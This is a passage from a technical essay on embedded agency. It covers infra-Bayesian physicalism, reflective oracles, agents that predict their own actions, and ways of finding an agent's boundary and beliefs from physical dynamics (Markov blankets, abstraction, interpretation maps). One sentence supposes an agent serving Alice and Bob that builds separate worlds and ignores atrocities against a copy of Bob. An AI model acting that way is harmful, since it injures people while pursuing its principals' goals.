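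Many people disagree, because they can imagine lives worse than death and worlds that would be better not to exist. Kosoy and Appel think it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists. This would explain the conflict without showing how to represent human preferences. They also say the formalism may be wrong. One could keep only the distributions in which as few programs run as possible, but then a more detailed description of the world could contradict a less detailed one. They expect this to interfere with learning.

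A stranger possibility is that someone who prefers death to great suffering may be giving some probability to an afterlife, since nobody can be certain that death ends experience. This could explain such choices, but it revises the beliefs we attribute to the person in order to preserve the theory. The remaining option is to accept the principle as correct.

When asked how the framework could describe people, Kosoy said she did not know. About a year after publication, she still called this the strongest objection and wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered the theory her best guess about naturalised induction. According to a later note in the text, there seem to be ways to avoid the principle.

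Kosoy and Appel think an agent that acted on someone's behalf under this principle would usually do little harm, because it would rarely have to choose between destruction and something worse. But they say it might do great harm if it tried to satisfy both Alice and Bob, because it might create a separate world for each of them and ignore that Alice's world contains atrocities against a copy of Bob.

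### Predicting one's own actions

Meulemans and colleagues include the agent in its own hypotheses without describing physical states. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, assigns a probability to every alternating sequence of actions and percepts. As in joint AIXI, the agent's own actions change the weights of its hypotheses.

If an agent's world-model includes its own computation, its action can be evidence about its surroundings. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program that is probably a copy of itself. Each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player 0. The agent gives probability 0.45 to the universe where both cooperate, 0.45 to the one where both defect, and 0.05 to each universe where they act differently. If it cooperates, its probability that the other program cooperates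 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. Defecting has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. An agent with separate beliefs about its policy and its environment would keep the probability at 0.5 whichever action it considered. It would therefore value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, and defect.

Causal decision theorists reject the first calculation because neither player's choice causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues use it partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because the predictive models used in machine learning also estimate such conditional probabilities. The calculation requires the agent's mixture of universes to give every action a positive probability, because one cannot condition on an action with probability zero.

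### Predictors that contain one another

For the agent's predictions to become accurate, its hypotheses must include a "grain of truth", meaning that its mixture of hypotheses gives every history at least a fixed positive fraction of that history's true probability. A mixture meets this condition if it gives the true universe any positive prior weight, and that weight bounds the total prediction loss, as in Solomonoff induction.

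But the true universe includes the agent, and the agent's actions depend on its own hypotheses. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other might follow. The first calculates its best response, which is missing from the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's predictions and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. The lists must contain the best responses of the agents that use them from the start.

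Benja Fallenstein and colleagues developed reflective oracles for this purpose in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a computer may be unable to answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than p?", where the machine can consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if it equals p.

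The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were greater than ½, the oracle would always have to answer yes, making 1 − r zero, a contradiction. If 1 − r were less than ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, making 1 − r one, also a contradiction. The only consistent value is r = ½. This doesn't break Wolpert's limit on a device that infers its own answer, because the oracle's answer is a fair coin toss and gives the machine no information.

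Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever without producing an output. A reflective oracle may assign output 1 any fixed probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and give the rest to output 0. This removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death, so a universe built from the oracle's answers never stops.

Meulemans and colleagues propose the reflective universal inductor, an alternative that keeps the missing probability. Given a history and a possible next bit, its oracle answers whether a single mixture assigns that bit a probability greater than p. The mixture includes all machines that may query the oracle a limited number of times per output bit. However, all agents that use the oracle must share the same prior, and the limit on queries rules out exact planning over an unlimited future.

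Neither oracle could be an ordinary computer program, because the mixtures built with these oracles learn every computable sequence, and no computable predictor can do that. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns lower probability, and the predictor never learns that sequence.

### Requirements and theorems

Meulemans and colleagues set out what a theory of this kind should achieve.

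1. Its policies, environments and universes include all computable ones.
2. Combining any included policy with any included environment gives an included universe.
3. Fixing the policies of some agents in an included environment with several agents leaves an included environment for the others.
4. An agent that plans using the mixture of all included universes is itself among the included policies.

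Joint AIXI fails the last requirement because its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a reflective oracle and unlimited planning satisfy it if a machine with the same oracle can produce the environment. These agents' predictions of both percepts and their own actions then converge to the true probabilities with probability one, even if other agents in the environment are also learning. Meulemans and colleagues prove similar results for agents that use the reflective universal inductor and plan further ahead and more precisely as time passes.

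When several of these agents interact, each eventually acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs and predicts almost correctly what will happen. The agents may still be wrong about the results of actions that none of them takes, just as AIXI may be wrong about an action it always avoids.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee good planning. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that, can fail to approach the best policy. They choose both the environment and the programming language that determines the prior, so their proof doesn't show that such failures are common.

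Another theorem is that under Solomonoff's prior, which favours short descriptions, beliefs about the agent and its environment are never independent. If an agent and its opponent each take 1,000 bits to describe but share nearly all their code, describing them together may take little more than 1,000 bits instead of 2,000. The prior therefore gives such a pair far more weight than it would if the two were treated as independent. The theorem holds for every programming language, although the language affects which agents count as similar.

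Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements omit several aspects of embeddedness, including changes to an agent's policy made by the agent itself or by the environment. A universe can describe an agent whose behaviour changes halfway through, but the theorems about planning agents assume that the agent keeps planning by the same method. They therefore do not apply to a robot that starts choosing actions differently because its processor has overheated.

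### Where the distinctions come from

In Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, the modeller still determines what the agent can distinguish by listing its possible percepts. A universe is a distribution over actions and percepts. The changing lamp with a fixed sensor and the fixed lamp with a changing sensor produce the same readings, so they count as one universe, and the agent cannot even express the question of whether the lamp is lit. When several agents share an environment, the modeller also specifies which part of the joint history each one receives.

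Infra-Bayesian physicalism derives more, because the bridge transform can show which physical states lead to which inputs, given a physical hypothesis and the agent's program, as it did for the lamp and the robot's arm. A modeller who moved the sensor would have to change the physics but would not have to add a new sensor map. However, the possible inputs are still a fixed list of observations and actions. Kosoy also allows that one might eventually reformulate the theory without physical states. The agent's distinctions would then no longer be sets of those states.

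The derivation also depends on knowing exactly which program is the agent. If damage to the robot's memory changes G into a slightly different program, the arm no longer depends on G, and the transform may find no run of the agent even though the robot still responds to the lamp. Kosoy and Appel list uncertainty about the agent's own source code among the remaining problems, with a later note that the theory may not need it.

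## Finding the agent and its sensors in a physical description

In all of these theories, someone first specifies the agent by listing its percepts, its options or the program it runs. Suppose instead that we know only the dynamics of the whole world, i.e. the probability of each next state given the present one. If the dynamics alone determined where the agent ends and what its sensors are, they would also determine what the agent can distinguish.

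### From a boundary to a sensor

Once someone has divided the world into a memory and an environment, the dynamics determine the agent's sensor. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) treats two environment states as equivalent if, for every current state of the memory, both give the same probabilities for the memory's next state. Each class of equivalent states is one possible sensor reading, so the sensor map doesn't need to be specified separately.

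Suppose the world consists of a lamp and a memory, each in state 0 or 1. At every step, the lamp keeps its state and the memory copies it. The two lamp states lead to different memory states, so the memory has two readings and can distinguish the lamp being on from it being off.

We can also describe the same four world states using the lamp and a variable D, which is 1 if the lamp and the memory disagree and 0 if they agree. After one step D is always 0, whatever the lamp's state, so if we treat D as the agent, it distinguishes nothing about the lamp. The transitions between the four states are the same in both descriptions. In physics, space suggests a division into parts, because influences pass between neighbouring places, but a bare list of states and transitions contains no such division.

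### Perception for a moving pattern

Some agents do not occupy a fixed set of variables. A glider in the Game of Life, for example, occupies different squares as it moves across the grid. Biehl and Polani therefore represent an agent as a pattern, which specifies the values of certain variables at certain times. A modeller chooses an "entity-set", the collection of patterns that count as things, and can then find what a pattern perceives at time t without specifying a sensor.

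1. Find all patterns in the entity-set that have the same past up to t and still exist at the next step.
2. Group them into branches according to what they are like at the next step.
3. List the surroundings at t that can occur together with at least one of these patterns.
4. Calculate the probability of each branch in each of these surroundings.
5. Put surroundings that give the same probabilities into one class. These classes are the perceptions.

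Suppose a row has three cells, with a body in the middle cell, and each outer cell is lit or dark. The body moves towards the light if exactly one outer cell is lit, and otherwise stays where it is. A cell goes dark when the body leaves it.

| Left cell | Right cell | Body's next position |
|---|---|---|
| dark | dark | middle |
| lit | dark | left |
| dark | lit | right |
| lit | lit | middle |

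If the entity-set contains the body's three possible paths, there are three branches. Two of the four surroundings lead to the same branch, so the body has three perceptions and eight distinctions. It can distinguish whether exactly one outer cell is lit, but not whether the left cell is lit.

The result depends on the entity-set. If only paths that leave the middle cell count as entities, the surroundings in which the body stays are excluded, and two perceptions remain. Counting every pattern as an entity would avoid this choice, but the probabilities of the branches would then add up to more than one, because patterns with the same past can occur in the same history. "The body moves left" and "the body moves left and the middle cell goes dark" are two such patterns. Biehl and Polani rule out such entity-sets because their definition otherwise doesn't give a unique set of perceptions.

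They also present the pattern-based definition as equivalent to the memory-based one when the agent is an ordinary memory. But the two differ for an agent that ignores the lamp while asleep. The memory-based definition always gives two readings because it considers every memory state, whereas the pattern-based definition gives the sleeping agent only one because it fixes the agent's past.

Biehl and Polani define action similarly. A pattern acts if another pattern in the entity-set could occupy the same place in the same surroundings but differ at the next step. The body in the example never acts, because its surroundings determine where it goes. A particle that moves at random would count as acting. They rely on the choice of entity-set, or on a later account of goals, to exclude such cases.

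### Markov blankets

Markov blankets have been proposed as a way to find the agent's boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 for graphs of causes and effects. There, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

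Supporters of the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of self-organising systems, use blankets to mark where a living thing ends. In a 2013 simulation, Friston let particles interact in a fluid and took the eight most densely connected ones as the inside. Their blanket formed a layer around them, like a cell membrane. He called the blanket states with causes outside "sensory" and the rest "active".

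In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues object that this treats a feature of the model as a feature of the world. The simulation included both electrochemical and Newtonian forces, but Friston used only the electrochemical ones to decide which particles were connected. A different threshold for counting particles as connected would also have changed the graph.

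The knee-jerk reflex is a hard case for using Markov blankets to find an agent's boundary. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick if a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon, the patient's brain sends a command, or both. Suppose the strike and the command each happen half the time, independently. If the neurons fire, the probability that the brain sent a command is 2/3. If we also learn that the hammer struck, that probability falls to 1/2. The command and the strike are therefore not independent once we know the neurons fired, so the command's blanket has to include the hammer. This criterion therefore makes the doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary.

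A finer model would put the tendon between the hammer and the neurons, so the tendon would replace the hammer in the blanket. But the boundary would then depend on the model's level of detail, and an even finer model would move it to the chemicals at the nearest synapse.

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that these are ordinary Markov blankets in a different mathematical setting, and that scientists can use them to model boundaries without claiming that the model is literally true. They can compare these models by how well each accounts for data. This is a reasonable way to do science, but it means the dynamics alone do not determine the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the best model also depends on the data available, since a brain scan that measures whole blocks of tissue can't support a model of individual neurons. *There is no "inference within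 a model"*, a commentary on their paper, argues that a programme of finding boundaries in Ramstead's way is not viable at all. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, instead propose a continuum between blankets as useful tools and blankets as real boundaries.

Memory raises a further difficulty. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off and hardly ever changes. A sensor reports its state correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a memory holds the previous reading. If the present reading is "on", the probability that the lamp is on is 90 per cent. That probability rises to about 99 per cent if the memory also holds "on", and falls to 50 per cent if the memory holds "off". The memory is therefore not independent of the lamp given the present reading, although everything it holds came through the sensor. *Knitting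 a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the assumption that a lack of direct connections is enough to produce a blanket.

Conditioning on both readings instead of only the present one restores independence here. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) similarly uses whole paths, defining a type of object by how its blanket behaves over time. This definition depends on the environment, so the same object may count as a different type in another environment.

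Blankets may also be too common to distinguish agents from objects such as stones. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that they are rare in small systems but that essentially all physical systems have them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) reports that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, if "soft" blankets that are not fully sealed also count.

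### Information that travels

John Wentworth argues that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to abstraction, which means discarding information about a system while keeping enough to predict some aspects of it. An agent smaller than its world has to discard information, so a theory of what it can safely discard should come first. The agent should keep the distinctions that carry information to distant parts of the world.

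Let X be the state of some region and Y the state of something far away. We group the values of X that give the same probability distribution for Y. This is the σ-algebra of a noisy sensor, with Y in place of the reading, and defining it doesn't require an agent.

Suppose a house has four identical lamps, and a distant meter records the total current they draw. The lamps have 16 joint states, but the meter separates them into only five classes, according to how many lamps are on. If we count each yes-or-no property of the joint state as a distinction, there are 65,536 distinctions, and the meter provides 32 of them. One of the 32 is whether exactly two lamps are on. The reading doesn't always determine whether the kitchen lamp is on.

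Someone has to specify which distant things matter, because a telescope pointed at the kitchen window would add the missing distinction. They also have to specify how small an effect counts, because each lamp slightly changes the light around the house. Under reversible laws, no detail of the world's state disappears completely, so without a limit on the size or location of effects, no detail would be safe to discard. The criterion also includes an encrypted bit that reaches a distant receiver, even if nobody there can decrypt it.

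A defender can reply that some information is available independently in many places, while most details can be recovered only from the combined state of many things. Instruments in different places can all measure a gas's temperature, but none records the path of each molecule. Agents with different sensors would then have reason to draw the same distinctions. This narrows the choice considerably, but we must still decide how many places are enough.

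Abstraction alone does not pick out agents, because a stone's position also affects distant things. Abram Demski objects that an agent is more like a flow through a fluid than a fixed piece of circuitry, because it persists and learns as its parts change. Wentworth replies that people could tell that cats pursue goals long before they knew about evolution, so a theory of agents does not have to start with the process that produces them.

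### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no description of a system settles whether it is an agent. They use a definition of agency with four conditions, each of which depends on a further choice.

| Condition | Choice it depends on |
|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | where to draw the boundary |
| It is the source of its actions | which causal variables to use |
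| It has a goal | which goals count as meaningful |
| It adapts to its inputs | which changes in behaviour count |

A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees illustrates the third condition, having a goal, because one could describe it as having exactly that goal. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. A fixed rule from inputs to actions meets the fourth condition, being adaptive, if any change of action is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

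What a system can distinguish depends on where we draw its boundary, but not on the last two choices. A thermostat separates the same temperatures whether or not we say it has a goal. An example from the physicist Niels Bohr shows why the boundary matters. A person feels for a wall with a stick. If the stick is part of the person, contact at its tip is a reading, and the person can distinguish whether the stick is touching a wall. If the person ends at the hand, the stick is part of the world and may be broken, so the person can no longer make that distinction, as with the lamp that had a breakable sensor.

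Some boundaries can be better than others, even though the boundary depends on a choice. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physics provides rules for converting speeds between frames. Similarly, in Bohr's example, the mechanics of the stick relate contact at the tip to pressure at the hand, so one can calculate how moving the boundary changes what the agent can distinguish. Abel and colleagues give no general rule for converting between boundaries. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention, following Daniel Dennett, is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour.

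### Reading beliefs into a machine

Even with a fixed boundary, a system's dynamics may not determine what its states represent. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines a machine by its internal states, its inputs and the probabilities of its next state. An interpretation adds a model of some hidden variable and an interpretation map, which assigns each internal state a probability distribution over that variable. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, Bayes' rule gives the new state's distribution.

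The paper's example is a counter that receives inputs of +1 and −1 and stores their sum, k. We can interpret it as deciding which of two sources its inputs come from, one that produces +1 three quarters of the time or one that produces it a quarter of the time. The map gives the first source a probability of 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ), which is 1/2 at k = 0, 3/4 at k = 1 and 9/10 at k = 2. Each step follows Bayes' rule. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed and an extra factor of ½.)

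Another machine stores separate counts, i for +1 and j for −1, both starting at 1. We can interpret it as estimating an unknown rate anywhere between 0 and 1, or as using only the difference i − j to decide between the same two sources. In state (3, 1), the first interpretation gives a 75 per cent probability that the next input is +1, and the second gives 70 per cent. In state (101, 99), the first gives 50.5 per cent, but the second still gives 70. Both interpretations are consistent, but the two states represent different beliefs only under the first.

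The definition depends only on the machine's own dynamics, so the beliefs may be false and the inputs may not come from a random source. Virgo and colleagues accept that choosing an interpretation always involves some freedom, and suggest that wider context might help, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for.

### What a rock distinguishes

If we can choose the map freely, a rock can distinguish anything. Suppose a rock warms through four temperatures during a morning while a lamp goes on, off, off and on again. If we map the first and last temperatures to "on" and the other two to "off", the rock's state matches the lamp's throughout. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in the 1980s to claim that ordinary physical objects perform every finite computation.

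This is ruled out if the map must also work for histories that could have occurred but did not. If the lamp had been off from the start, the rock would have been at the same temperature and the map would have given the wrong answer. The requirement is not arbitrary, because a distinction concerns what would be different if the world were different. But applying it requires a set of possible histories, and if the lamp warms the rock even slightly, the rock's temperature does depend on the lamp.

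The consistency condition also limits how a system can be interpreted. Suppose heat makes a rock jitter so much that any of its states can follow any other, whatever the input. Bayes' rule allows only one new belief distribution after a given input, but the rock may end up in any state. Every state must therefore represent the same belief under any consistent interpretation.

However, this condition excludes too much because it depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If random faults can take a computer from any state to any other, even with a probability of one in a trillion, the computer also fails the condition. Including the computer requires ignoring transitions below some probability threshold, which someone has to choose.

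The condition also excludes too little. Suppose a rock lies with its flat side either up or down and never moves. We can map "up" to certainty that the first source is active and "down" to certainty that the second is. Bayes' rule never changes a belief held with certainty, so this interpretation is consistent, and the rock would count as a reasoner.

We could exclude this rock, and anything else that ignores its inputs, by requiring that, from at least one state, two inputs that the model considers possible lead to different beliefs. But a rock on a flat field that moves one pace east or west with each shove has exactly the same dynamics as the counter. Once it has been shoved east two more times than west, it counts as 90 per cent sure that the first source is active.

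| Rock | Can its states represent different beliefs? | Can inputs lead to different beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Jitters between all its states | no | no |
| Never moves | yes | no |
| Moves one pace per shove | yes | yes |

This last result makes some sense, because the rock's position records the shoves and someone could use it to keep score. But the rock does nothing with the record, and one might reasonably reserve "agent" for systems that do. Virgo and colleagues likewise suggest reserving the word for machines whose interpretation also includes deliberate actions. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) extends the approach to goals as well as beliefs.

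A different limit is to penalise complicated maps, as with complicated bridge hypotheses. If a lamp changes at random for a thousand steps, a map from the warming rock's temperatures to the lamp's states usually needs about a thousand bits, as many as the lamp's history. For a working light sensor, "1 means on" is enough however long the history is. Changing the language of description alters these lengths by at most a fixed amount, so for a long enough history the sensor's map is shorter in every language. But both interpretations of the machine with two counts have short descriptions that don't grow with its history, so which one the penalty favours can still depend on the language.
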